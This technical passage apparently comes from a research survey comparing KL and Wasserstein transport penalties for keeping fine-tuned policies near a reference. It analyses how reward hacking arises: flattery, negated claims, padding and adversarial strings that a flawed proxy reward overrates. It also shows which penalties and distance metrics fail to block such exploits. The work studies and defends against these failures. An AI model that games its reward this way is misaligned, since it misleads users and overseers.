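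The bound can absorb some jumps at a price. Suppose the error changes by at most $L\,d(y,y')+J$ between any two different outputs, so that it is smooth apart from jumps of total size $J$. Some cheapest plan leaves in place all the probability that the two policies share, and only the moved part can pay for a jump. The rise in mean error is then at most

$$L\,W_1(\pi,\pi_0)+J\cdot\mathrm{TV}(\pi,\pi_0).$$

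For policy A in the three-token example, with $L = 1$ and $J = 0.3$, the limit rises from 0.17 to 0.43. For a deterministic robot policy, even a tiny change of action in a state gives a total variation of 1 there, so the limit for that state includes all of $J$ however close the new action is to the old one.

Dynamics can be discontinuous in robotics too. A foot that clears the edge of a step by a millimetre leads to a quite different next state from one that catches it, so $L_p$ is infinite in any idealised model of rigid contact. *Dual-Frontier* (2026), which asks when an agent can trust a learned model of its environment, derives a $W_1$ bound similar to that of Asadi and colleagues and calls the Lipschitz assumption "indispensable". If future value is discontinuous in the state, a small distance between predicted and actual states does not guarantee a small error in value.

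Random noise in the actions offers a way round this. Maran and colleagues add Gaussian noise with standard deviation $\sigma$ to every action of both policies. Two intended actions that lie close together then produce almost the same mixture of actual actions, and averaging over the mixture smooths out any jump. If the total future error never exceeds $Q_{\max}$ in size, their theorem limits the change in discounted error to

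$$\frac{Q_{\max}}{\sigma\,(1-\lambda)}$$

times the average $W_1$ between the policies' intended actions, with no condition on the smoothness of the environment. The guarantee covers the noisy policies, so it is worth having only if the noise does not spoil the behaviour. Maran and colleagues trained policies with three algorithms on three simulated tasks (a pendulum, a lunar lander and a two-legged walker) and found no significant drop in at least seven of the nine cases, even with noise close to the radius of the action range. They measured the ordinary task return, so the experiment shows that the noise is often affordable, and leaves open whether it reduces exploitation of a flawed proxy.

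### Measuring and enforcing smoothness

Using the bound as a guarantee requires a value for $L$. A literature search up to October 2026 found no published measurement of this constant for a reward model's error. The obvious way to estimate it is to collect outputs with both proxy and true rewards and compute the change in error per unit of distance for many pairs. The largest ratio is only a lower bound on $L$, because an unsampled pair may have a larger ratio, and an exploit is by nature an output missing from the sample.

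The proxy's own Lipschitz constant is easier to control. The composition lemma in Asadi and colleagues implies that a neural network's constant is at most the product of its layers' constants, so limiting each layer's constant limits the whole network's. They report that this helped with learned models of an environment, but it could backfire for a reward model. If adding the word "not" to a response sharply lowers the true reward, and the proxy can only change gradually, then the proxy's error must change sharply.

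*Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* uses smoothness differently, as a way to detect errors in the proxy. It assumes that the true reward is $L_*$-Lipschitz. If the proxy then changes by more than $K$ between two outputs at most $\delta$ apart, and $K > L_*\delta$, the proxy must be wrong about that pair. Let $P$ be the probability that two outputs drawn from the policy form such a pair. The paper proves that the proxy's loss in predicting human preferences exceeds the true reward's by at least

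$$2\,\big(s(K)-s(L_*\delta)\big)^2\,P,\qquad s(z)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

With $K = 2$ and $L_*\delta = 0.5$, the factor in front of $P$ is about 0.13.

The training method penalises the squared norm of the policy gradient, which measures how quickly the expected proxy reward changes with the model's parameters, to keep the policy away from such places. A second gradient, taken at slightly displaced parameters, is enough to estimate the penalty's effect. The theoretical argument is that flat regions in parameter space lead to flat regions in action space, and therefore to fewer steep pairs. It assumes a Gaussian policy over continuous actions and a smooth proxy.

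The experiments measured a true reward and used language models, which meet neither the Gaussian nor the continuity assumption. In one run, a model with half a billion parameters learned grade-school mathematics from the judgments of a larger model that had the correct answers. The gradient norm rose as the policy began to exploit the judge and the true reward collapsed. Regularising the gradient prevented the collapse and gave a higher true reward. It also outperformed a KL penalty across the paper's tasks. A related technique periodically resets the KL penalty's reference policy to the current policy. It also found flatter regions where the reward model was more accurate, even though it gives up the fixed reference.

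This is evidence that steepness is a useful warning sign in those tasks. It gives no value for $L$, and it does not test a transport penalty, because the gradient term does not measure distance from a reference policy. The paper also does not establish whether the method avoids regions where the proxy is flat and wrong. $L\,W_1$ gives its best guarantee against gradual errors of that kind. The sharp errors that gradient regularisation targets make $L$ too large to be useful. The two methods might therefore complement each other, but testing this would require an experiment that uses both and scores the true reward.

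## Theory: how the support constraint is lost

The Lipschitz guarantee depends on how far probability moves, not on how likely the outputs that receive it are under the reference policy. A KL penalty penalizes an output more heavily the rarer it is under the reference, and rules it out if its reference probability is zero. A transport penalty has no term for this rarity. Deriving the optimal policy under each penalty shows how replacing KL with transport removes the support constraint.

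### The two optimal policies

Fix a prompt, so that rewards and policies depend only on the output $y$, and let the policy be any distribution over outputs. For the KL penalty, define the tilted policy

$$\pi_{\mathrm{KL}}(y)=\frac{\pi_0(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta}}{Z},\qquad Z=\sum_y \pi_0(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta}.$$

Solving this for $r(y)$ and substituting the result into the penalised objective gives

$$\mathbb{E}_\pi[r]-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_0)=\beta\log Z-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{KL}}).$$

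The first term on the right is the same for every policy, and the second is largest when $\pi=\pi_{\mathrm{KL}}$, so the tilted policy is the optimum. It multiplies each reference probability by a factor that depends on the proxy reward, and an output with zero reference probability keeps zero. He, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *GARDO*, write the optimum as a ratio between two outputs:

$$\frac{\pi_{\mathrm{KL}}(y_1)}{\pi_{\mathrm{KL}}(y_2)}=\frac{\pi_0(y_1)}{\pi_0(y_2)}\,\exp\!\Big(\frac{r(y_1)-r(y_2)}{\beta}\Big).$$

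For the transport penalty, choosing a policy and then its cheapest coupling amounts to choosing the coupling directly, with the single requirement that its rows add up to the reference:

$$\max_{\gamma}\sum_{y,y'}\gamma(y,y')\,\big[r(y')-\beta\,d(y,y')\big]\quad\text{subject to}\quad\sum_{y'}\gamma(y,y')=\pi_0(y).$$

No condition links one row to another, so each row has its own solution. All the probability at the reference output $y$ moves to

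$$T(y)=\arg\max_{y'}\big\{r(y')-\beta\,d(y,y')\big\}.$$

This formula does not include $\pi_0(y')$, the reference probability of the destination. The reference policy determines how much probability starts at each $y$, but not where it ends up.

Song, He and colleagues (2023), in *Provably Convergent Policy Optimization via Metric-aware Trust Region Methods*, prove the same formula for trust regions over a finite set of actions. Their reference is the previous policy, and the advantage (an action's estimated gain over the policy's average) replaces the proxy reward. Omura, Mukuta and colleagues (2025), in *Offline Reinforcement Learning with Wasserstein Regularization via Optimal Transport Maps*, train a network to compute the map itself, which moves each logged action to a new one that maximises estimated value minus a multiple of the squared distance. They consider it a benefit that $W_2$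 stays finite when the supports of two policies do not overlap. When the proxy is flawed, the same property lets a policy reach exploits that the reference never produces.

### What moves, and how far

Probability leaves an output $y$ only if some other output $y'$ satisfies $r(y')-r(y)>\beta\,d(y,y')$. If the proxy's slope never exceeds $\beta$, the reference policy is already optimal. Song and colleagues give the same threshold for actions, expressed as the largest ratio of advantage difference to distance over all pairs. The Lipschitz guarantee requires $\beta=L$, so probability moves only where the proxy is steeper than the error bound.

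The benefit of the threshold is that a small, noisy difference in the proxy moves no probability under $W_1$, whereas under KL any difference shifts some probability. Song and colleagues connect this contrast with their Wasserstein updates' better tolerance of rough advantage estimates. However, an exploit that scores far above its neighbours easily exceeds the threshold.

A $W_1$ penalty can also make the policy jump. Suppose the outputs are points on a line and the proxy rises with constant slope $g$. The optimal policy stays at the reference while $g<\beta$, then moves all its probability to the end of the permitted range once $g$ exceeds $\beta$. A squared $W_2$ penalty removes the jump. It moves each reference output $y$ to the $y'$ that maximises $g y'-\beta(y'-y)^2$, which is $y'=y+g/(2\beta)$.

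Suppose the reference is a normal distribution with standard deviation $s$. Multiplying its density by $e^{gy/\beta}$ and renormalizing leaves the variance unchanged and shifts the mean by $s^2g/\beta$. With $g=\beta=1$, the shift is $s^2$.

| Standard deviation $s$ | Shift under KL | Shift under squared $W_2$ |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.5 |
| 0.1 | 0.01 | 0.5 |
| 0.01 | 0.0001 | 0.5 |
| 0 | 0 | 0.5 |

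The penalties' strengths can't be compared within a row because $\beta$ has different units in the two columns (reward per nat of KL, and reward per squared unit of distance). The trend down each column doesn't depend on the units: as the reference's standard deviation $s$ shrinks, the KL penalty restricts the policy more tightly, but the squared $W_2$ penalty does not. At $s=0.1$, a shift of 0.5 is five standard deviations, where the reference density is about four millionths of its peak.

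### An example with three answers

Suppose the reference model gives a plain answer $a$ with probability 0.8, a good answer $c$ with probability 0.2, and an exploit $b$ with probability one in a billion (the first two probabilities are rounded). The exploit is a slight variation on the plain answer, at a ground distance of 0.1 from it. The good answer is quite different from both, at a distance of 2 from each.

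| Move all probability to | KL | $W_1$ |
|---|---|---|
| Exploit $b$ | 20.7 | 0.48 |
| Good answer $c$ | 1.61 | 1.6 |

The KL divergence is $\ln 10^9$ for moving all the probability mass to $b$, the exploit, and $\ln 5$ for moving it all to $c$, the good answer. The corresponding $W_1$ distances are $0.8\times 0.1+0.2\times 2=0.48$ and $0.8\times 2=1.6$. KL therefore penalizes the exploit about thirteen times as heavily as the good answer, while $W_1$ penalizes it less than a third as heavily.

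Suppose the proxy rewards are 0 for $a$, 1 for $c$ and 1.5 for $b$, and the true rewards are 0, 1 and $-1$. With a $W_1$ penalty, the probability at $a$ moves to $b$ whenever $1.5-0.1\beta$ is positive, which means any $\beta$ below 15. The probability at $c$ stays put if $\beta$ exceeds 0.25. For every $\beta$ between these values, the trained policy gives the exploit $b$ 80% of the time, and the true reward falls from 0.2 to $-0.6$. This is reward hacking as Laidlaw and colleagues define it. For $\beta$ above 15, no probability moves. No value of $\beta$ moves probability from $a$ to $c$, because $b$ has a higher proxy reward and is closer. With a KL penalty and $\beta=0.1$, the trained policy puts 99.98% of its probability on the good answer $c$ and less than one part in a million on the exploit.

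This is consistent with the Lipschitz guarantee. The error rises from 0 at $a$ to 2.5 at $b$ over a distance of 0.1, so its Lipschitz constant $L$ is 25, and training with $\beta=25$ leaves the reference policy unchanged.

The result depends on where the exploit lies. If $b$ and $c$ swap positions, so that the good answer is at distance 0.1 from $a$ and the exploit is at distance 2 from both, then any $\beta$ between about 0.27 and 10 moves all the probability to the good answer. The transport penalty works well over this wide range only because the exploit happens to be far away under the metric.

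### A price rather than a ban

A language model turns its scores into probabilities with a softmax, which exponentiates and normalises them, so every token and every text has positive probability. A KL penalty forbids only outputs that have zero probability under the reference model, so here it forbids none. It only requires rarer outputs to have a larger advantage in proxy reward before they become likely. By the ratio formula, the exploit $b$ becomes as likely as $c$ once its advantage reaches $\beta\ln(0.2/10^{-9})$, or $19.1\beta$. The advantage is 0.5, so this happens when $\beta$ falls to about 0.026. At $\beta=0.02$, the KL-penalised policy produces the exploit 99.7% of the time.

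Some exploits incur a very large KL penalty. Kwa and colleagues used an automatic search to find token strings that Starling, a 7-billion-parameter reward model, scored highly. Under the reference, a Llama 2 chat model, such a string had a log-probability of about $-1{,}340$. A policy that produced the best string 1% of the time and otherwise matched the reference would have a KL divergence of 13.35 nats, and its average reward would rise by less than 0.03.

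Other exploits incur only a small KL penalty because the reference model already produces them. Suppose a reward model overrates flattery, and 1% of the reference model's answers are flattering. A policy that always flatters, with the same relative frequencies among flattering answers, has a KL divergence of only $\ln 100$, or about 4.6 nats. The divergence depends on how common flattering answers are as a class, even if each individual answer is extremely rare. Losing the KL penalty on rarity therefore matters much less for bad behavior already common in the reference model than for exploits that emerge during training.

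There is also a case for letting a policy leave its reference. In work on image generators, He and colleagues argue that the reference is usually suboptimal, so a constant KL penalty keeps the policy from finding good outputs that the reference lacks. If two images have equal proxy rewards but one is much rarer under the reference, it is also much rarer under the KL-optimal policy, however good it is. In a small demonstration, they pre-trained a diffusion model (a generator that turns noise into samples step by step) on a mixture of normal distributions and then rewarded several separate clusters. The reward failed to rise when the KL coefficient was large, and the model collapsed onto few clusters when it was small. Their full method reached all the high-reward clusters, including the one where the reference had the lowest density.

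That method still uses KL, but only on about 10% of the samples in each batch, choosing those that rank much higher by proxy score than by the scores of two other reward models. It also periodically resets the reference to a recent copy of the policy. He and colleagues thus try to distinguish new outputs that are good from those that merely score well. A transport penalty does not make this distinction because it uses only the proxy score and the distance.

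### Errors with heavy tails

Charging for rarity fails when large errors are not rare enough. A distribution is heavy-tailed if the probability of exceeding $t$ falls more slowly than any exponential $e^{-at}$. Kwa and colleagues prove that for a heavy-tailed reference distribution, some other distribution has a mean as high as one likes and a KL divergence as small as one likes. Their proof raises the total probability of values above $t$ to $c/t$, for a constant $c$. The mean then rises by at least about $c$, because a share $c/t$ of the probability now lies above $t$. The KL divergence is at most about

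$$\frac{c}{t}\,\log\frac{1}{\Pr_{\pi_0}(\text{value}>t)},$$

and under a heavy tail the logarithm grows more slowly than $t$, so this tends to zero.

Suppose, for instance, that the reward error under the reference exceeds $t$ with probability $t^{-3}$ for all $t \ge 1$. The table uses $c=10$. For the $W_1$ column, the ground distance between two outputs is the difference between their errors, so the error has a Lipschitz constant of 1.

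| Threshold $t$ | Probability above $t$: reference | New policy | Rise in mean error | KL | $W_1$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $10^4$ | $10^{-12}$ | $10^{-3}$ | 15 | 0.02 | 15 |
| $10^6$ | $10^{-18}$ | $10^{-5}$ | 15 | 0.0003 | 15 |

The KL penalty nearly vanishes while the error remains, whereas $W_1$ penalises the error in full. With the KL penalty, the tilted policy has an infinite $Z$, so the objective has no finite maximum.

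Kwa and colleagues extend the theorem to language models, where each step appends one token and the reward depends only on the finished text. A policy can therefore reproduce any reweighting of whole texts. If the true reward has light tails, its average also approaches the reference policy's value as the KL divergence goes to zero, even while the proxy reward grows without limit. They call this catastrophic Goodhart, after Goodhart's law that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. Training won't necessarily find such policies, and they can't exist if the proxy reward is bounded.

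Their measurements showed little sign of heavy tails. The scores of a 1.4-billion-parameter reward model on random tokens looked roughly normal, as did Starling's on 16,000 texts from a Llama chat model. Starling's scores on 30,000 random strings were ambiguous. Because these are distributions of the proxy reward and not of its error, they suggest that the errors are light-tailed but don't prove it.

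Light-tailed error is also not enough by itself. Kwa and colleagues prove that if the error is light-tailed and independent of an unbounded true reward, weakening the KL penalty raises the true reward without limit. This can fail without independence. In one of their examples, the true reward is standard normal, and the error has mean zero at every value of the true reward but varies only where that value lies between $-1$ and 1. Selecting for ever higher proxy scores then favours outputs with large errors, and their average true reward levels off at no more than 1. Kwa and colleagues suspect that this kind of dependence explains the overoptimisation Gao and colleagues saw in 2023.

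$W_1$ fails in a different case, when the error grows faster than distance. Suppose the error at distance $d$ from the reference's usual outputs is $d^2$, and the policy moves a probability of $d^{-1.5}$ out to that distance. The $W_1$ distance from the reference is then $d^{-1.5}\times d=d^{-0.5}$, and the added mean error is $d^{-1.5}\times d^2=d^{0.5}$. At $d=10^4$, the policy moves one millionth of the probability, which gives a $W_1$ distance of 0.01 and raises the mean error by 100. At $d=10^6$, the $W_1$ distance is only 0.001 and the mean error rises by 1,000. Since the penalty shrinks as the error grows, no coefficient $\beta$ prevents this.

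The reference does not need heavy tails here, or any tails at all. If it is a standard normal distribution, the same move has a KL divergence of about $d^{0.5}/2$, which grows in proportion to the added error, so a KL penalty with a coefficient above 2 outweighs that error at large distances. KL thus controls steep errors that are light-tailed under the reference, which $W_1$ does not, but it fails on smooth, heavy-tailed errors that $W_1$ controls.

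A squared $W_2$ penalty would also control the quadratic error, since moving the same probability adds $d^{0.5}$ to the penalty. But it fails against an error that grows as $d^3$. Many distances between texts have an upper limit (cosine distance cannot exceed 2), so probability cannot move arbitrarily far under them. A large error at a modest distance is still possible, as in the three-answer example.

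### Combined penalties and other repairs

Because KL and $W_1$ fail in different cases, an obvious repair is to use both, with separate coefficients $\beta_1$ for $W_1$ and $\beta_2$ for KL. The KL term keeps the optimum inside the reference's support. By the dual form of $W_1$, the combined optimum is

$$\pi(y)\;\propto\;\pi_0(y)\,\exp\!\Big(\frac{r(y)-\beta_1 f(y)}{\beta_2}\Big),$$

where $f$ is the 1-Lipschitz function that attains the distance between this policy and the reference. The transport term corrects the proxy for the worst smooth error, and the KL term tilts the reference toward the corrected proxy. If the true error is the sum of an $L$-Lipschitz part and a part that is sub-Gaussian under the reference with variance factor $\sigma^2$, the bounds of the previous section add up, and the mean error rises by at most $L\,W_1+\sigma\sqrt{2\,\mathrm{KL}}$. A rare spike such as the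 exploit $b$ belongs in the second part.

In the three-answer example, a $W_1$ penalty with $\beta_1=0.2$ moves all the probability to the exploit. Adding a KL penalty with $\beta_2=0.1$ puts 99% on the good answer and leaves about 0.003% on the exploit. The KL term provides all of that protection. The exploit would be even rarer without the transport term, because $W_1$ discourages the distant good answer far more than the nearby exploit. The transport term is worth adding only where the error grows with distance.

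A different divergence can take KL's place as the partner. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards*, propose the Rényi divergence of order $\alpha>1$,

$$D_\alpha(\pi\,\|\,\pi_0)=\frac{1}{\alpha-1}\log\mathbb{E}_{\pi_0}\big[(\pi/\pi_0)^\alpha\big],$$

which tends to KL as $\alpha$ approaches 1 and reacts more strongly to large probability ratios. Under a limit on this divergence, the optimal policy is normally proportional to $\pi_0(y)\,(r(y)-t)_+^{1/(\alpha-1)}$, where $t$ is a threshold below which outputs get no probability. It still multiplies the reference, so zeros stay zero, but the factor grows as a power of the reward and no longer exponentially. They prove that a fixed limit keeps the reward gain finite for a class of heavy tails, those that fall at least as fast as $\exp(-t^\theta)$ for some $\theta>0$.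 The $t^{-3}$ tail lies outside this class. It has a finite variance, however, so the chi-squared bound of the previous section covers it. In the two rows of the heavy-tail table the chi-squared divergence is about $10^6$ and $10^8$, growing while KL shrinks.

Zhang and colleagues also trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model against a small proxy reward model and used a stronger gold model to track its performance. To create heavy tails, they raised the absolute values of the proxy scores to powers of up to 10 and kept the signs. Under the KL penalty, the gold score rose and then collapsed while the proxy score kept rising. Under Rényi penalties of order 2 to 10, the gold score typically rose and levelled off. The same contrast appeared when they trained a policy to search for token strings that exploit a reward model. Some of the benefit may come from higher orders penalizing the same policy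 more heavily, since the coefficient was 1 for every order and a Rényi divergence never decreases as its order rises. Zhang and colleagues did not test a transport distance, but they name Wasserstein distances as another possible way to control tails.

A support constraint is a blunter option that lets probability move only to outputs whose reference probability exceeds some threshold. A transport penalty then affects how probability is distributed among those outputs. With a threshold of one in a million and $\beta=0.2$, the three-answer policy moves entirely to the good answer. The threshold is harder to set for text, since almost every long answer has a tiny probability. It can be applied to each token instead, but that constraint is weak, because 500 tokens with probability 0.01 each make an answer with probability $10^{-1000}$. A strict threshold also blocks the new outputs that He and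 colleagues want to reach.

The ground cost can impose the same constraint if it is infinite for any move to a forbidden output. Making the cost infinite beyond a set radius is easier to specify, since it requires no reference probabilities, but it ignores how rare an output is. In the example, a radius of 1 would block the move from $a$ to the good answer but allow the move to the exploit. A softer option adds a rarity penalty to the distance term, such as $\kappa\ln(1/\pi_0(y'))$ whenever probability moves to $y'$. With $\beta=0.2$ and $\kappa=0.1$, the move from $a$ to $b$ is worth $1.5-0.02-2.07=-0.59$ and the move from $a$ to $c$ is worth $1-0.4-0.16=0.44$, so the policy again chooses the good answer. The result is no longer a Wasserstein distance, because the cost of a move now depends on its direction.

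Unbalanced transport lets a plan start from probabilities that differ from the reference's, and penalizes the mismatch. This can lower the total penalty on a given policy but never raise it, because every ordinary transport plan remains available. Suppose the mismatch penalty is a KL term with coefficient $\rho$ on the starting probabilities. The optimum then multiplies the starting probability at each $y$ by a factor proportional to $\exp(v(y)/\rho)$, where $v(y)$ is the maximum of $r(y')-\beta\,d(y,y')$ over $y'$. It still sends that probability to the same destination $T(y)$, because the KL term restrains only where probability starts, and the exploit depends on where it ends up. With $\beta=0.5$ and $\rho=1$, the exploit's share in the example rises from 80% to 86%, because $a$ is a more valuable starting point than $c$.

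### Why entropic smoothing does not restore the support

The Sinkhorn distance adds an entropy term to the transport problem, and because KL is also an entropy-like quantity, one might expect it to bring back the missing constraint. The optimal policy shows that it does not. If $\tau$ is the weight of the entropy term in the penalised objective, each row of the coupling becomes a softmax:

$$\pi(y')=\sum_y\pi_0(y)\,\frac{\exp\big([r(y')-\beta\,d(y,y')]/\tau\big)}{\sum_z\exp\big([r(z)-\beta\,d(y,z)]/\tau\big)}.$$

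Song and colleagues derive this form for their Sinkhorn trust region. Probability that would have gone to a single destination now spreads over every possible output, with the largest share going to the best destination. The formula still doesn't include the destination's reference probability, so every output that the reference never produces now receives some probability. Na and colleagues use a plain entropy term of this kind for language models and note that it makes couplings denser. In the three-answer example with $\beta=1$ and $\tau=0.5$, smoothing lowers the exploit's share only from 80% to about 76%.

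With a Sinkhorn penalty, the optimal policy differs from the reference even when the proxy reward is constant. *Non-Convex Robust Hypothesis Testing using Sinkhorn Uncertainty Sets* (2024) shows that when the transport cost is half the squared distance, the smoothing kernel around each point is a normal distribution whose variance equals the smoothing weight. A policy that only minimised the Sinkhorn cost would therefore copy the reference with added Gaussian noise.

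The support depends on the base measure, the distribution against which the entropy term compares the coupling's destinations. Plain entropy uses a uniform base measure. Work on uncertainty sets around data shows this dependence explicitly, and the adversary there solves the same kind of maximisation. *Sinkhorn Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2021) requires the solution to give zero probability wherever the base measure does, because the entropy term is otherwise undefined. In *Sinkhorn Ambiguity Sets for Distributionally Robust Control* (2026), an ordinary Wasserstein worst-case distribution is supported on just two points, while the Sinkhorn version with a continuous base measure covers the whole space. More smoothing brings the solution closer to the base measure. *A Data-Driven Approach to Robust Hypothesis Testing Using Sinkhorn Uncertainty Sets* (2022) finds that, in the limit,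 each data point spreads uniformly with respect to the base measure. For a language model with plain entropy, that limit is a policy that picks tokens uniformly at random.

Using the reference policy as the base measure restores the support constraint. Each exponential in the softmax is then multiplied by the $\pi_0$ of its destination, and the exploit's share in the example drops to about two parts in 100 million. By the chain rule for KL, the entropy term relative to the reference equals $\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_0)$ plus a term that measures how strongly the coupling ties destinations to starting points. This version of Sinkhorn therefore includes the KL penalty that transport was meant to replace, and the penalty weakens as $\tau$ shrinks.

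## How the ground metric decides which exploits are cheap

With no support constraint, only the ground distance between a reference answer and an exploit holds the policy back. The threshold from the previous section says that a move from an output $x$ to an output $y$ pays when its proxy gain per unit of distance exceeds $\beta$:

$$\frac{r(y)-r(x)}{d(x,y)}>\beta.$$

The left side is the reward gain per unit of distance. As $\beta$ falls from a high value, probability first moves from $x$ to the output with the highest gain per unit of distance. At lower values of $\beta$, several outputs may have a positive net gain, $r(y)-r(x)-\beta\,d(x,y)$. The probability then moves to the output with the largest net gain, which may not be the one with the highest gain per unit of distance.

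A single $\beta$ can allow good changes and block exploits only if every exploit has a lower gain per unit of distance than every good change. Multiplying all distances by ten has the same effect as multiplying $\beta$ by ten, so the distances to exploits matter only relative to the distances to other changes.

If two different outputs lie at distance zero, the ratio is infinite and no $\beta$ blocks the move between them. The policy can then pick the output with the highest proxy reward from each group of outputs at distance zero from each other, without penalty. The Lipschitz guarantee also fails within such a group, unless the reward error is the same for every output in it.

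### Distances between actions

For continuous actions, the default is Euclidean distance between action vectors, which depends on the units. In an invented example, a gripper's action consists of a force between 0 and 40 newtons and a wrist rotation over a range of 6 radians. One exploit squeezes 4 newtons harder, another turns the wrist by 1.5 radians, and each raises the proxy reward by 1. In raw units the distances are 4 and 1.5, so the wrist exploit has the higher gain per unit of distance, 0.67 against 0.25. Dividing each coordinate by its range changes the distances to 0.1 and 0.25, which gives the squeeze the higher ratio, 10 against 4. With force in kilonewtons and no rescaling, any change of force would incur almost no penalty.

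Rescaling doesn't help with thresholds. If a glass breaks at 20 newtons, going from 19 to 21 covers a distance of 0.05 on the rescaled axis, and going from 5 to 15, which does no harm, covers five times that distance. A designer who knows the threshold can add a fixed amount to the force coordinate above 20 newtons. But an egg breaks at a different force, so this adjustment has to depend on the state.

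The alternative is to measure actions by what they lead to. Zhu and colleagues mention kinematic distance for manipulation and geodesic distance (the length of the shortest available path) for navigation, and they list a badly specified ground cost among the choices that decide whether a transport method works. Bisimulation metrics go furthest in this direction. They call two states close if every action earns similar rewards in both and leads to similar next states, where "similar" refers to the same metric again:

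$$d(s,t)=\max_a\Big\{\,|r(s,a)-r(t,a)|+\lambda\,W_1^{d}\big(P(\cdot\mid s,a),P(\cdot\mid t,a)\big)\Big\}.$$

Here $P$ gives the distribution of next states, $\lambda$ is the discount factor, and $W_1^d$ is the transport distance with $d$ itself as the ground metric. The same expression without the maximum compares two actions in a single state.

The reward in the formula has to be the proxy, since that is the only reward available. The best achievable returns after either of two actions then differ by at most the distance between the actions, so the gain per unit of distance never exceeds 1, and any $\beta$ above 1 keeps the policy from changing. If two actions lead to the same next states and differ only in immediate reward, the gain per unit of distance is exactly 1, whether or not the extra reward is deserved. Exploits and real improvements of this kind become worthwhile at the same $\beta$,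 so the metric can't separate them. Dropping the reward term doesn't help, because the only solution of the remaining equation puts all states at distance zero. It has to be replaced by some other description of outcomes, such as whether the glass broke, and choosing that description requires knowledge about what matters.

Pacchiano, Parker-Holder and colleagues (2019), in *Learning to Score Behaviors for Guided Policy Optimization*, leave the choice of ground metric to the designer. They start from the idea that two policies can act alike locally yet behave very differently overall. They use a map, called a behavioural embedding, to turn each trajectory (the full record of states, actions and rewards in one run) into a point in a behaviour space, then take a smoothed Wasserstein distance between the two policies' distributions of points. The embedding can be as simple as the final state,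 the list of all actions, a count of visits to each state, or the total reward.

An embedding may map different trajectories to the same point. Pacchiano and colleagues count this in favour of transport, because the probability ratios that KL requires are then hard to define, but it is a danger for a penalty against exploits. Suppose a robot can walk around a vase or take a shorter path to the same spot and knock it over. Under the final-state embedding, the distance between these paths is zero, so if the proxy rewards speed, the robot can gain reward by switching to the shorter path without any added penalty. In one of their demonstrations, the embedding is a particle's mean displacement along the horizontal axis, so vertical movement is penalized only where it changes that mean. If the embedding is total proxy reward and the ground metric is absolute difference, every improvement gains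 one unit of proxy reward per unit of distance, which is the same problem as with bisimulation.

Pacchiano and colleagues also describe a variant that compares the two policies' actions at probe states chosen by the user. A distance of zero means the policies behave the same in those states, but they may still differ in other states. They say that they use only simple heuristics for the embeddings and that their paper is about the framework.

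### Distances between texts

Edit distance counts the word or character insertions, deletions and replacements needed to turn one text into another. It penalizes paraphrase more than contradiction, because negating a sentence adds or swaps a word, while restating it replaces most of them. *Similarity Gates Approve Reversals* (Frias, 2026) measured this pattern with token overlap, the number of shared tokens divided by the number of distinct tokens across both texts. Overlap with the original instruction was about 0.72 when people reversed it and about 0.06 when they restated it faithfully in fresh words. If the distance is one minus the overlap, a faithful restatement needs more than three times as much proxy reward as a reversal to offset its penalty.

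Token-embedding distance compares the vectors that a language model stores for single tokens. Na and colleagues use Euclidean distance between the reference model's token embeddings and treat the distance as infinite beyond each token's 512 nearest neighbours. This works well for words with similar meanings, such as "cat" and "kitten". But the penalty compares next-token distributions one position at a time, after the same preceding text. Suppose the reference would write "is not safe" and the trained policy writes "is safe". The penalty includes the distance between "not" and "safe" at one position. After that, both models continue the same text and may well agree on every word, in which case the reversal adds no further penalty.

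Na and colleagues checked their penalty against BERTScore, which uses word embeddings to rate how similar two texts are. Across responses, the correlation between the negative penalty and BERTScore was 0.22 on a summarisation dataset and 0.17 on dialogue, compared with 0.17 and 0.02 for KL. Both of the penalty's correlations are still weak, and BERTScore also uses embeddings, so it may miss the same changes that the penalty misses.

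A sentence embedding turns a text into one vector, and the distance between two texts is usually one minus the cosine of the angle between their vectors. This can recognise paraphrases that share no words. For vectors of length 1, cosine distance is half the squared Euclidean distance, so it shrinks small distances relative to large ones. An edit at cosine 0.96 and an unrelated text at cosine 0.10 have cosine distances of 0.04 and 0.90, a ratio of 22. Their Euclidean distances are 0.28 and 1.34, a ratio of under 5. If $\beta$ is set so that the unrelated text gets the same penalty under both distances, the edit's penalty under cosine distance is about a fifth as large as under Euclidean distance.

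A rough comparison of the three for some typical exploits, with a faithful rewrite in the last row:

| Change | Word edit distance | Token-embedding distance, summed over positions | Sentence-embedding distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Not" added or removed | One word | One position | Small, often less than for a paraphrase |
| Dose or other number changed | One word | One position or a few | Small |
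| "May" replaced by "will" | One word | One position | Small |
| Flattering first sentence | Every word of it | Positions where the reference would not flatter | Falls as the rest of the answer gets longer |
| Padding | Every added word | Mostly where each digression starts | Depends on the encoder and on the topic |
| Faithful rewrite | Nearly every word | Many positions | Moderate |

The entries for flattery and padding in the last two columns are deductions from how the distances work. The token-embedding distance doesn't penalize filler that the reference model would also produce, and after three sentences of filler the reference model may well produce a fourth. For the last column, suppose the sentence vector is the average of $n$ token vectors. Adding $k$ tokens moves it $k/(n+k)$ of the way toward the average of the new vectors, if the old vectors don't change. A 12-token compliment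 in front of a 300-token answer moves it about 4% of the way, and padding as long as the answer moves it halfway.

### Measurements on negation, numbers and certainty

Cao (2025), in *Enhancing Negation Awareness in Universal Text Embeddings*, tested eight general-purpose embedding models and two older baselines on sentence pairs that people had rated for similarity. A program added or removed a negation in the first sentence of each pair, and Cao compared the result with the second sentence. Among pairs rated nearly equivalent, the eight models placed the paraphrase closer to the original than the negation in 77% of cases on average. In the other 23%, a transport penalty based on these distances would penalize reversing the meaning less than paraphrasing it. For one pair about polar-bear DNA and obesity, the BGE-base model gave the paraphrase a cosine similarity of 0.88 to the original and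 the negation 0.96, which makes the paraphrase three times as far from the original in cosine distance.

Cao also used a benchmark called SemAntoNeg, where the correct paraphrase combines a negation with an antonym and the two wrong candidates differ in meaning. The eight models averaged 59%, while the two baselines scored 31% and 35%, about the same as the 33% expected from guessing. The best model, which has 7 billion parameters and is built on a language model, reached 82%. Newer and larger models distinguish polarity better, but not reliably, since another 7-billion-parameter model scored 59%.

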